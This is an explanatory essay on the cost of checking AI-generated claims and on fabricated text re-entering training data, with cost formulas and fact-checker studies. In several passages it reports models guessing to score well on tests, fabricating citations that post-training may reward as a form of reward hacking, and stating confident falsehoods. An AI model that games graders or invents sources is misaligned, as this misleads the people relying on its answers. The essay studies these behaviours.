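# The cost of checking AI-generated claims, and the feedback of fabricated text into training data

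## What are the two problems, and how are they connected?

Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are programs that developers train on very large amounts of text to write text. They write quickly and cheaply, but some of what they write is false. This creates two problems. First, anyone who wants to rely on the output has to check it, and more output means more checking. Second, unchecked errors can end up on the web, where developers gather text to train later models, so those models may learn the errors.

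### Claims and fabrications

A claim is a single statement that can be true or false on its own, and one sentence often contains several. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the answers that Reddit's AI search tool writes, therefore splits each answer into the smallest propositions that a checker can test separately against evidence. Illingworth (2026) describes an ordinary case in *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*. He asked Claude to summarise a study he had co-written, and Claude described it as a 2019 paper proving that poetry boosts memory by 27%. That summary contains separate claims about the date, the effect on memory and the size of the effect. The paper actually came out in 2018, analysed poems that two community groups had written about environmental change, and did not measure memory.

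A typical chatbot answer contains more claims than that. A 2025 OpenAI chart, *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, shows four models averaging about six to eight correct claims per answer. For GPT-4o, 12.9% of claims were incorrect, but 20.6% of answers contained at least one major incorrect claim. Each claim adds another chance of error, so a whole answer is usually less reliable than any one of its claims.

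Splitting text into claims takes judgement too. FActScore, an early tool for this, works on biographies but does not generalize to other subjects, according to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). A later tool, VeriScore, extracts only the claims that evidence could confirm or refute, because much of any answer is advice or opinion.

A fabrication, which most researchers call a "hallucination", is a claim, source or detail that a model invented and presented as fact. Many false claims are not fabrications. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks. Many of the answers were accurate, but the chatbots repeatedly gave outdated figures or rules as current. Those figures and rules had been correct when they were published, so the chatbots had not invented them.

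### Why a fluent model fabricates

Developers first train a model on huge amounts of text, adjusting it until it gives high probability to the words that actually come next. Nothing in the text marks a statement as true or false. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that spelling errors disappear as models grow because spelling follows consistent patterns. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not memorised a date can only produce a plausible one.

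Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proved that such errors arise even when the training text contains no mistakes at all. They compare writing with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Any model that writes can also sort: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. If the sorting goes badly, the writing must go badly as well:

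error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors (a person has one correct birthday and 364 possible wrong ones), and δ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. Both are small in the cases that matter. For facts without any pattern, a model that has completed only this first stage should have an error rate at least as high as the share of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If a fifth of the birthdays appear once, it should get at least a fifth wrong.

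A model could avoid all this by answering "I don't know", and developers could teach it to do so in post-training, the second stage of training. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guessed birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. If a wrong answer lost a point, the same guess would lose almost a whole point on average. OpenAI compared two of its models on a test of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, ranks first by accuracy, with 24% right against 22% for the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini. But o4-mini got 75% wrong and almost never abstained, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and abstained on the rest.

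Some tests do penalize wrong answers, and their results show that a model can know more without guessing less. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models, reported that Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy the company had measured, 67.2%, but attempted an answer to 72.6% of the questions it did not get right. The equivalent figure for Gemini 4 Argon was 4% on the revised question set of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026).

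It is less certain whether training specifically rewards invented sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to twelve openly available models at different stages of training. Post-training raised the fabrication rate from 4.8% to 56.7%, and asking for citations raised it sharply in post-trained models but not in the others. That fits the idea that post-training favours answers that look well sourced, because a fake reference looks as good as a real one to a rater who never looks it up. But a model that had only learned to follow instructions might behave the same way. Telling the two explanations apart would require varying the reward during training, which Naboulsi did not do.

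The best current measurement of how often models fabricate is for references. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 biomedical passages and asked models without web search to supply it. For the five models first released in 2026, 35.3% of responses named a paper that the researchers could not find in any of four bibliographic indexes. Across individual models, old and new, the rate ranged from 10.2% to 98.4%. The model with the lowest rate, Claude Opus 4.8, declined to answer about half the time. A chatbot with a search tool may well do better.

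### External checks, and why confidence is no substitute

An external check tests a claim against something other than the model that made it, such as a source, a database, an experiment, an expert, or a proof checker (a program that verifies every step of a formal proof). Topaz and colleagues checked each reference by searching for its title in the four indexes, reviewing every close match by hand, and testing whether the identifier led to the same paper. Only 51.7% of the references that passed had the right authors. When the authors were wrong, typically the first was real and the model had invented the others. The researchers did not check whether each paper supported the passage that cited it, which is harder and needs an expert.

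A check can also end without an answer. *ElementCheck* (2026), a method for testing long texts, allows three verdicts: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or is insufficient. The third is common on obscure subjects. *LLMPEDIA* (2026) reports an audit of 20,092 claims from encyclopedia articles written by models. As the subjects became more obscure, the share of claims that checkers could confirm fell from 94% to 56%, while the share they could show to be false stayed below 2%. *LLMPEDIA* interprets this as a sign of missing evidence rather than less truthful models. That interpretation is generous, because fabrications about obscure subjects are also hard to refute.

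*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that readers can save work by relying on a model's confidence instead of checking its claims. A confident wrong answer gives the reader no cue to look anything up. Asking again doesn't always help either. The researchers put each question in 30 different wordings, varied the instructions and settings, and found errors that persisted throughout, with the model never answering correctly or expressing doubt. They also re-evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or reducing fabrication. The detectors flagged openly doubtful answers more often than confident errors, so they worked best where the reader already had a warning. Signals from inside the model revealed more about the persistent errors than its wording did, which leaves some room for improvement.

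Chatbots that search the web do part of the checking as they write, but they mix sourced and unsourced claims in one answer. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that claims unsupported by any retrieved page scored lowest for factual accuracy.

### From web page to training set, and round again

A crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, saves copies of an enormous number of web pages. Developers filter out duplicates, spam and pages that score badly on measures of quality, then train the model on what remains, together with text from other collections. *Innovation* (2026), a theoretical paper on hallucination, lists Wikipedia, Reddit, news, books, blogs and scientific papers among the sources. The filters mostly test how a page reads, so a well-written page with a false claim has a good chance of getting through.

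In a hypothetical case, a student asks a model for help with a review article, and the model invents a reference on wound healing, "Dekker and Rowe (2017)". The journal exists and the title suits the sentence, so neither the student nor the reviewer looks it up. The article appears online, a crawler copies it, and a training-data filter keeps it because it is clean scientific prose. A later model trains on the article and learns to associate Dekker and Rowe with wound healing. When another student asks that model for sources, it may supply the same reference, and this time a hurried search for the title will turn up a published article that cites it.

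The early steps of this loop certainly happen. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) cites a count of more than 4,000 fabricated references in studies published between January 2023 and February 2026. Topaz and colleagues mention a surgical paper in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

There is less evidence for the final step. Fifty of the passages that Topaz and colleagues used had carried a fabricated reference in print, but the models almost never reproduced it and invented a different one instead. A reference that appears in only one paper may be too rare for a model to learn, though some of the tested models had probably finished training before the papers appeared. A model would be more likely to learn and repeat a false claim that appears on hundreds of pages.

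If a model learns the reference, improving its ordinary training will not remove it. *Innovation* describes a well-known theory of hallucination, from Kalai and Santosh Vempala, in which a fact is whatever the source text contains. By that standard, a model that repeats "Dekker and Rowe" has made no mistake. Something outside the text has to mark the reference as false, and even a published correction may not be enough. Full Fact (2026) found that several chatbots gave misinformation about false claims circulating online both before and after the charity published its fact-checks.

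The two problems are therefore connected through publication. The less people check before they publish, the more fabricated text can enter later training sets. If later models fabricate more as a result, people will have more to check.

### Older worries and current forecasts

Both problems are older than chatbots. In 2013 the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini remarked that refuting nonsense takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. Wikipedia's editors have long known the second problem as circular citation, in which an unsourced claim enters an article, a journalist copies it, and an editor then cites the journalist as the source. In 2008 an American student made up the name "Brazilian aardvark" for the coati, a relative of the raccoon, and added it to the animal's Wikipedia article. Newspapers and books repeated the name, and some of them later served as evidence for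 it.

One common forecast is that checking will limit how useful AI can be, since a thousand pages of output are worth little to someone who can verify ten. Another is that models will get worse as they train on more synthetic text, which is text written by a model, whether true or false. Researchers call this decline model collapse. Ma (2026), in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs*, applies the argument about checking to science. A plausible paper used to take expertise and months of work, and that requirement kept out much of what was unreliable. AI has made such papers easier to produce without making them comparably easier to check. Ma counts AI training data among the things the resulting papers pollute.

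The opposite expectation is that better models will fabricate less, automated verifiers will make checking easy, and developers will filter bad text out of their data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) supports this view. It reports that the model made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor on conversations that users had flagged for mistakes, and states that OpenAI filters its training data.

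Ma doubts that better AI is enough, because paper mills and careless authors can keep using worse models however good the best ones become. This seems right. Ma also argues that an improvement in writing multiplies output with little extra work, whereas someone must apply an improvement in checking to each item separately. This argument is less convincing as it stands, because a program that checks references can also run on a million papers, and Ma does not measure how the effort of writing and checking changes as models improve.

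Filtering machine-written text out of the training data throws away true claims along with false ones, and it keeps every error that people made themselves. To remove false text instead, somebody must identify it by running external checks on a large part of the web. Cleaning the data this way depends on checking first becoming much less work.

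## How does the cost of checking grow with the amount of output?

As a first approximation, the cost of checking grows in proportion to the output:

cost of checking = answers × claims per answer × cost per claim

The time needed to check claims grows in proportion to the number of claims. Suppose a company collects 1,000 answers from a chatbot, each containing 20 claims, and a person needs three minutes to check one claim. Checking all 20,000 claims would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work.

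Skipping the checks gets riskier as texts get longer. If each claim has a 1% chance of being false, and errors are independent, a text of 100 claims is entirely true with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) applies the same arithmetic to an AI agent's multi-step tasks, where one wrong step can spoil the result. Liang has a person inspect the work often enough that each stretch between inspections has at least an 80% chance of containing no error. That allows 22 steps between inspections at a 1% error rate, but only 4 at a 5% error rate. A longer task needs proportionally more inspections, as the linear rule predicts, but better models need far fewer, since an error rate of 0.1% allows 223 steps between inspections.

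Real errors are often not independent. If a model invents a study, its authors, date and findings are all false. For the same overall error rate, this clustering leaves more than 37% of the texts free of errors and concentrates the errors in the rest.

### Where checking grows faster than output

A long text can take more work per claim than a short one. Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard (2026), in *NOVA*, a mathematical theory of AI systems that learn from their own verified discoveries, suggest this cost for checking one item:

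cost = τ0 · ℓ^β, with β ≥ 1

Here ℓ is the length of the item, τ0 is the base amount of work, and β sets how steeply the work rises with length. With β = 1, the formula is the linear rule. With β = 1.5, a text twice as long takes 2.8 times the work, and with β = 2 it takes four times. Avestimehr and colleagues offer the formula as a stylised example and do not estimate β. β is probably close to 1 for a list of separate facts and higher for a long proof or legal argument, where the checker has to keep returning to earlier pages.

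Checking claims against each other is the clearest case of work growing faster than output. A report may give a trial's size as 400 patients on one page and 350 on another, and each figure looks fine until someone compares them. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs among n claims, so 20 claims make 190 pairs, 100 make 4,950, and the company's 20,000 make about 200 million. Instead of comparing every pair, a sensible checker sorts the claims by subject and compares only those that could conflict. If the groups stay the same size as the output grows, the work again grows roughly in proportion to the output.

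Liang applies the same count to people instead of claims. Everyone on a team has to coordinate with everyone else, and AI makes this harder because each person produces more output for the others to integrate. Under Liang's assumptions, the fastest team for a task of 5,000 decisions has 100 people without AI, but only 18 when agents multiply each person's output tenfold. If checking needs similar coordination, twice as many checkers will be able to check less than twice as much.

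### Where it grows more slowly

If the 20,000 claims include only 5,000 different ones and the company records its results, checking takes 250 hours instead of 1,000. Fact-checkers rely on the same kind of reuse when they publish a verdict on a popular rumour for everyone to use. Reusing results helps less with fabricated references, because models tend to generate a new one each time, as Topaz and colleagues found.

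A second saving comes from checking several items at once. During the Second World War the American economist Robert Dorfman proposed a cheaper way to screen recruits for syphilis: mix several blood samples, test the mixture, and test the men individually only if it is positive. *Pooled testing and its applications in the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021) gives the expected number of tests per person for a pool of s people when a share p of them is infected:

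tests per person = 1/s + 1 − (1 − p)^s

The first term is each person's share of the pooled test. The rest is the probability that the pool is positive, in which case everyone in it needs another test. With the best pool size, the total is about 2√p, so a 1% infection rate requires about a fifth of a test per person. Above an infection rate of about 31%, the method saves nothing. It works best when the positives fall into the same pools. In an example from *Network Group Testing* (2020), with 1,000 people, a 5% infection rate and pools of ten, the expected number of tests is 507, but it could be as low as 151 if the infections were clustered.

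Pooling helps with claims only when one check can clear several of them for about the same effort as checking one. If ten regional figures add up to the official national total, a single comparison clears all ten, unless errors cancel out. Ten unrelated claims with ten different sources still need ten checks. Pooling also depends on the error rate, and the share of untraceable references that Topaz and colleagues measured for recent models is already too high for Dorfman's method.

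Agents that work in steps are better suited to it. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) considers a verifier that inspects the work after every k steps and sends the whole segment back if it contains an error. For a task of n steps with error rate ε, and a check that costs as much as c steps, the expected cost is:

cost = (n/k) × (k + c) × (1 − ε)^(−k)

Suppose a task has 100 steps, each step has a 1% chance of error, and each check takes as much work as five steps. Checking after every step brings the total work to the equivalent of 606 steps. Checking after every 20 steps reduces it to 153, while checking only at the end brings it to 287, because a single error then forces the agent to start again. These figures assume that the verifier never makes a mistake and that a long segment takes no more work to check than a short one. The second assumption is realistic for some automated tests but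 not for a human reader.

### Measuring the error rate and removing the errors

Sampling saves far more than either of these methods, but it answers a different question. Penn State's *Computing Necessary Sample Size* gives the standard formula for estimating a proportion p to within a margin M:

n = (z/M)² × p(1 − p)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. If about 5% of the chatbot's claims are false, measuring that rate to within one percentage point requires checking about 1,825 randomly chosen claims. This would take the company less than a tenth of the time needed to check every claim. The formula does not include the total number of claims, so a sample of the same size would be enough for two million.

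But 5% of 20,000 claims is 1,000 false ones, and checking the sample would find only about 91 of them. In a batch of two million with the same error rate, checking a sample of the same size would still find about 91, out of 100,000. The company can use a sample to decide whether to use the chatbot at all, or whether a batch needs a full check, but the sample is almost no help to a reader who relies on one particular claim.

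Removing every error takes at least one check per claim, and usually more, because verifiers make mistakes too. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of false claims as true. If a text starts with 1,000 false claims, one pass leaves 100, two leave 10, and three leave 1. If it starts with 100,000, getting down to 1 takes five passes. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, in general, the number of successive checks needed to reach an error rate δ grows with log(1/δ). As a body of text grows, the work needed to get it down to a fixed number of errors therefore grows slightly faster, because each claim also needs more passes.

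This calculation assumes that each pass has an independent chance of catching the error. If the verifier misses the same false claims every time, more passes won't remove them. Kim and colleagues found persistent errors, which suggests that asking one model repeatedly is a poor way to get independent checks.

### What share can a fixed team check?

The calculations so far assume that checkers have as much time as they need, but in practice the number of checkers is limited, at least in the short run. Faster writing then helps surprisingly little, as a formula from Avestimehr and colleagues shows. A budget of B covers B/(cost of generating + cost of checking) fully checked items. If a claim takes one minute to produce and three to check, 1,000 hours are enough for 15,000 claims. If producing a claim takes no time, the same hours are enough for 20,000, and no further improvement in writing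 can raise that number.

People may publish the extra output anyway, and then the checked share falls. The economist Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, writes it as:

checked share = m + (1 − m) × V/(κG), up to a maximum of 1

There are G items to check. A machine can do a share m of the checking regardless of volume, and a person needs κ hours per item to do the rest. The human checking would take κG hours in total, but only V hours are available, so people complete a fraction V/(κG) of it.

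In Gan's example, machines do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, so the checked share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the volume doubles, people have time for only a quarter of their part, and the share falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.4. The unchecked amount triples, because 60% of the doubled volume is three times as much as 40% of the original. At ten times the original volume, the checked share is 0.24, and it keeps falling towards 0.2, the share that machines can check. If machines could do all the checking, the share would stay at 1.

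The formula treats human capacity as fixed, but it isn't always. At ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, Gan found that the number of reviews had kept pace with submissions since 2021, at about four per paper, so by that count the checked share has not fallen. But reviews have become shorter since their length peaked in 2022, and reviewers have become less confident. Counting a hurried review as one check can therefore hide a decline in checking.

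A team that cannot check everything can choose what to check. In *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026), nine AI workers vote on an answer, and a check replaces the majority's answer with a verifier's. Among equally close votes, the gain from checking is the majority's error rate minus the verifier's. When all checks cost the same, moving one from a low-gain case to a high-gain case reduces total errors. The gain disappears or turns negative in cases where the verifier tends to fail when the workers do. Another approach, from *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026), is to run a cheap check on everything, accept or reject the clear cases, and send the doubtful ones to an expensive check.

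Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured how much work people save by reviewing an AI tool's least confident answers first, using documents like those that financial firms handle. People had to review everything when the tool gave no indication of its confidence, but only 49% of the output when it cited its sources and stated its confidence. The remaining errors stayed below the 1% target in 17 of 20 test configurations. Having the tool reread its own work lowered the reviewed share to 44%, but it took about twice as long and met the target in only 16 configurations. Most of the test documents were artificial and tidier than real ones. On summaries of real company filings, the tool's stated confidence was almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones.

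### When is a check worth its cost?

An unchecked claim costs, on average, its chance of being false multiplied by the harm it would do. A check is worth its cost if:

cost of the check < error rate × share of errors the check catches × harm per error

If a check catches every error, the break-even error rate is the cost of a check divided by the harm of an error. Baudin (2017) traces this rule to W. Edwards Deming, an American expert on factory quality control, who used it to decide whether to inspect incoming parts. A factory should inspect every part if the error rate is above break-even, and none if it is below. For the company's three-minute checks, an error that takes ten hours to fix gives a break-even rate of 0.5%. With 5% of the claims false, the company should check them all. If an error takes only half an hour to fix, the break-even rate is 10%, and the company should check none.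 The rule requires a reasonably stable error rate, which the company can measure most quickly by checking a sample.

The value of a check depends on the share of errors it catches. *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) examines a chain of AI agents in which a check can catch errors inherited from an earlier agent but not new ones. A more expensive check is justified only if its extra cost is no greater than the extra harm it avoids. When most errors are new, even a check that catches every inherited error is worth little. Looking up references has a similar limit, since it doesn't catch citations to real papers that do not support the claim.

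Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, goes further and asks how long a person should spend looking for an error. In one example it takes five minutes on average to find an error if there is one, ten minutes to repair it, and 600 minutes to deal with it if it gets through. The break-even error rate is 5/(600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best time to spend is:

checking time = 5 minutes × ln(error rate / 0.85%)

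This is about 12 minutes per draft for a model that is wrong in 10% of its drafts, and less than a minute for one that is wrong in 1%. In both cases the checker stops when another minute of searching would cost as much as it is expected to save, which happens when 0.85% of drafts still contain an error. A better model therefore saves checking time but doesn't reduce the errors that get through until its own error rate drops below 0.85%, at which point checking would cost more than it saves. The exact result depends on Lijo's assumption that each further minute has the same chance of finding a remaining error. The logarithmic rule doesn't hold for other search patterns.

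Trusting the model too much is a worse mistake than trusting it too little. In the same example, a checker who thinks the model is ten times more reliable than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per task once missed errors are counted, while one who makes the opposite mistake loses about seven. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI reviewer checked figures in short business briefs. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was given the true rate. The experiment used only one model, and people may behave differently.

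Before a user can safely stop checking, they need evidence that the error rate is below the break-even point. To be 95% sure that it is below 0.85%, they must check 352 drafts and find no errors. They have to start the count again for a new model or a new kind of task.

A company may skip worthwhile checks when its readers bear most of the harm from errors. Suppose a false claim wastes ten hours of readers' time in total but only half an hour for the company that published it. At a 5% error rate, each unchecked claim wastes an average of 30 minutes for readers and 1.5 minutes for the company. A three-minute check would save far more time overall than it takes, but the company would spend more time on it than it saved.

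### Will checking stay tied to human time?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build this conflict of interest into a model of the whole economy. They compare two costs for every task. In the simplest version of the model, these are:

cost to automate = difficulty of the task / computing power

cost to verify = wage × feedback time / experience

Feedback time is how long it takes to learn whether a result is right, which may be milliseconds for a programming error and years for an investment. Experience makes verification cheaper because an expert can often judge the result without waiting. Firms automate a task when an AI agent costs less than a worker's wage, and they can verify the agent's work when the cost of checking is within their budget.

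Tasks fall into four groups, depending on whether they are cheap to automate and whether they are affordable to verify. The dangerous ones are cheap to automate but too expensive to verify. Firms have a reason to automate these anyway, because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the harm.

As computing power grows, the cost to automate falls towards zero for every task. The cost to verify does not depend on computing power, so it stays the same. If agents eventually do every task and people can afford to verify only half, the other half goes unverified. Catalini and colleagues expect verification to get harder, because junior workers lose the routine tasks that teach them to recognise mistakes, leaving fewer experienced checkers later. Gan models the same mechanism but notes that any shortage would appear only when the affected juniors reach senior positions, and that nobody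 has tested the prediction yet.

The gap grows because the second formula leaves out computing power, so much depends on whether verification stays tied to human time. In the model it does, partly by definition. Once a check is automated, as with a unit test that runs a piece of software and compares the result with the expected one, it counts as ordinary production instead of verification. The verification that remains is therefore human work, but the model does not include an estimate of how much will remain.

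Catalini and colleagues also consider letting AI do the verifying. The cost to verify is then the lower of the human cost and the computing cost, and the computing cost falls towards zero, so the measured gap closes. They remain pessimistic because they assume that an AI verifier shares many blind spots with the model it checks, which they represent with a large penalty for correlated errors. That worry is reasonable when one language model checks another trained on similar text, but it applies much less to a program that looks up a reference in a database or checks a formal proof, because such a program does not judge whether a claim sounds plausible. Avestimehr and colleagues therefore treat AI systems for proving theorems as a case of nearly perfect verification.

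The assumption about human time is therefore weak for claims that a program can compare with a reliable source or a formal rule. It is much stronger for predictions and strategic advice, where more computing power may do little to reveal the truth sooner. Even there, feedback time is an imperfect measure of the cost of checking. It may take five years to learn whether an investment succeeded, but nobody has to spend those five years checking it. Catalini and colleagues count the waiting time because someone remains liable for the result throughout.

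Liang also expects human effort to remain the limit, but for a different reason. In this model, a task consists of E decisions, and the agent cannot reliably guess what the person wants for a share ν of them. The person has to specify those decisions, verify the output, correct errors and divide the task into parts:

human effort = (ν + verification + correction + division) × E

The last three terms in the brackets measure average human effort per decision. A better agent reduces the total in brackets, but the effort remains proportional to the size of the task. In simulations with 5,000 decisions, of which 30% were new to the agent, a more capable agent reduced human effort from 0.84 to 0.36 units per decision, but the effort still doubled when the task doubled. The simulations are not evidence for the rule, because they use the same assumptions, and Liang acknowledges that linear growth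 is an assumption of the model.

Liang also lists conditions under which the rule would not hold. If a machine can check the result, human verification may take the same small effort for a large task as for a small one. Someone would still have to specify the new decisions, since a test can reject a wrong answer without showing what the person wanted. If an agent could learn the person's preferences during the task, the effort needed to specify it might grow only with the logarithm of the size of the task.

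Liang's model assumes that verification is meaningful only if a person inspects at least a fixed fraction of the output. This is true for finding individual errors, but a sample of fixed size is enough to measure an error rate.

The two models also differ in how better AI affects the cost of checking. In Liang's simulations, the more capable agent lowers the cost of verifying each decision from 0.05 to 0.02, whereas in Catalini and colleagues' main model, more computing power does not change the cost of human verification. Even under Liang's assumption, the total work depends on how fast output grows. If output rises tenfold while effort per decision falls from 0.84 to 0.36, people still have more than four times as much work.

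## What does it cost to check a claim today, and how far can machines do it?

A careful human check of a claim costs several dollars. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, hired three professional annotators to check claims from chatbot answers to questions about rumours on Japanese social media. All three judged every claim, and their judgments together cost about $7.50 per claim. The average answer contained 11.3 claims, so checking a full answer cost about $85.

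This was a fairly easy job, because a program had already searched the web and collected up to ten pages per claim. The annotators only had to read the pages and decide, but they still could not settle 29% of the claims. Of those they settled, 21% were false. Under the break-even rule, a $7.50 check that catches every error pays for itself at that error rate if a false claim does more than about $36 of harm. At a 5% error rate, the harm has to exceed $150. A single annotator would have cost only $2.50 per claim, but nobody would have caught that person's mistakes.

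*Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes sessions in which 22 people checked an article with the help of AI tools. They averaged six verdicts in 24 minutes, or about four minutes per verdict, close to the three minutes in the company example. About one verdict in nine was "unverifiable".

Contested public claims take far longer to check. Manually fact-checking one nontrivial claim takes between a day and two weeks, according to *The Role of Context in Detecting Previously Fact-Checked Claims* (2021). That estimate is older than ChatGPT, but professional fact-checkers still produce little compared with chatbots. *Fact-check?* (2026) draws on a collection of 118,112 claims that 39 organisations checked in English between 1995 and 2025. About 10,500 chatbot answers of the length Niwa and colleagues measured would contain as many claims. Most claims in a chatbot's answer don't need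 this kind of checking, though. Fact-checkers choose prominent and doubtful claims, and they rated only 8% of those in the collection true.

### How an automated checker works

An automated checker first splits the text into claims. Suppose someone asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, and a chatbot replies that it normally costs money and that the number to call is 119. A language model splits the reply into separate statements and rewrites each one to make sense on its own. In the version Niwa and colleagues used, the model replaces pronouns with names, restores missing dates and causes, adds context, and confirms that evidence could settle the statement. One resulting claim is that calling an ambulance in Japan normally costs money.

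The second step is a search. The model turns the claim into keywords, and a program sends them to a search engine. Niwa and colleagues' program requests 30 results and keeps at most ten, all from a list of 1,397 approved sites such as government departments, newspapers and listed companies. The checker then looks through those pages for a passage that bears on the claim, in this case a statement that ambulance users in Japan pay nothing. It compares the passage with the claim and gives a verdict of supported, refuted or not enough information. In this example, the claim is refuted. Each verdict also needs a date, because the answers to 46% of the questions in the study could change over time. If each of the four steps goes right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all four go right only 81% of the time.

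FActScore (Sewon Min and colleagues, 2023) made this approach popular. It checked each fact in a biography against Wikipedia. Having people check the 6,500 biographies in its main evaluation would have cost an estimated $26,000, or $4 each. Google DeepMind's SAFE (2024) used Google searches instead of Wikipedia, so it could handle many more subjects. It cost about 19 cents per answer, roughly a twentieth of the human price. SAFE agreed with human annotators on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in 76.

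Search agents have since replaced both tools. An agent can open a page, read it and decide what to look up next, so it can trace a claim to its original source. Tests of checkers have changed too. In theirs, Niwa and colleagues record the date each verdict held, the page that settled it, and whether the claim answered the user's question or was an aside.

### What a machine check costs

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *VEX-Bench*, compared the cost of producing false news articles with the cost of checking them. Seven models wrote the articles, and a search agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked them. The average article cost 1.45 US cents to write and 17.86 cents to check, which is 12.4 times as much. Five of the seven models show how widely the ratio varies:

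| Model that wrote the article | Writing (US cents) | Checking (US cents) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169 |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 0.14 | 20.67 | 147 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.07 | 16.76 | 15.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.24 | 16.87 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Average over all articles | 1.45 | 17.86 | 12.4 |

Nearly all of this variation comes from the cost of writing, which differs more than thirtyfold between models, while the cost of checking stays between 15 and 22 cents. The ratio therefore rises whenever writing gets cheaper, even if the cost of checking doesn't change. For planning a budget, the 18-cent cost of checking is more useful than the ratio.

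Web searches make up about two thirds of the cost of checking an article. Huang and colleagues assumed a price of 2.5 cents per search, and the agent ran between four and five searches per article. Even if language models cost nothing to run, each check would cost more than 11 cents, so further savings depend mainly on cheaper searches or on reusing earlier results. These figures are estimates, calculated from the number of searches and the length of the agent's transcripts.

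Asking a model for a verdict in a single request is cheaper still. *MUCH* (2025), a test set for detecting false claims, used two OpenAI models to label claims as correct or incorrect. The 13,000 requests cost roughly $50, or about 0.4 cents each. Machines can therefore check an entire article for a small fraction of what people charge to check one claim, but the savings depend on how often the machines are right.

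### How often automated checkers are wrong

When Niwa and colleagues gave six models a claim together with the page that settled it, the models reached the right verdict 65% to 75% of the time. Answering "supported" every time would have been right 53% of the time. The two strongest commercial models in the test, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, scored about 74% to 75%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released better models, which would probably score higher.

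The researchers also varied what the models were given to read. They scored the models from 0 to 1, giving the three verdicts equal weight. GPT-5.1 scored 0.55 from memory alone, 0.77 with the decisive passage, and 0.70 with a whole page. Its score barely changed further when it had to choose among up to ten pages. The weakest model, a small open one, fell from 0.69 with the passage to 0.46 with up to ten pages. A real search is harder, because the test pages always included the passage the annotators had relied on.

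Four small open models were much worse at checking claims when they saw the user's question and the chatbot's full answer along with the claim and the evidence. One of them labelled 54% of claims as supported when it saw only the claim and the evidence, and 93% when it also saw the full answer. Niwa and colleagues suggest that these models treated the surrounding answer as evidence for the claim. The commercial models were much less affected, but showing a checker only the claim and the evidence is an easy precaution.

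All six models also judged direct answers to the user's question, where errors mattered most, less accurately than supporting details. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 67% of the direct answers and 77% of the details. Only a quarter of the claims were direct answers, so the average score mostly reflects the details.

References are harder for language models to check than one might expect. *GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested thirteen models with web search on 100 references, half of them valid, presented one at a time. The models' average accuracy was 38%, below the 50% expected from random guessing. They rejected only 46% of the invalid references, so their false-acceptance rate, the share of false claims that a verifier passes as true, was about 54%. The best model, Baidu's ERNIE, reached 56% accuracy by rejecting almost everything, including 44 of the 50 valid references.

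The thirteen models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. Ignorance alone doesn't easily explain a score so far below chance. The chosen references may have been unusually misleading, or the researchers may have counted unreadable answers as wrong. The result is still a good reason not to ask a chatbot whether a reference is real, but it is a poor estimate of current models' error rate.

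An ordinary program does this job better. Xu and colleagues' tool extracts the title from each reference, looks for it in academic databases and then on the wider web, and accepts the reference if the closest title it finds is more than 90% similar. It processed 2.2 million references and flagged 2,530. Sixteen people took about a month to review the flagged references and found that about half were valid. At that pace, the same team would have needed about 72 years to review all 2.2 million by hand.

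To estimate how many invalid references the program had missed, the team checked 400 that it had accepted and found no invalid ones. That is encouraging, but the error rate could still be as high as about 0.75%, which would mean more than 16,000 mistakes among 2.2 million references.

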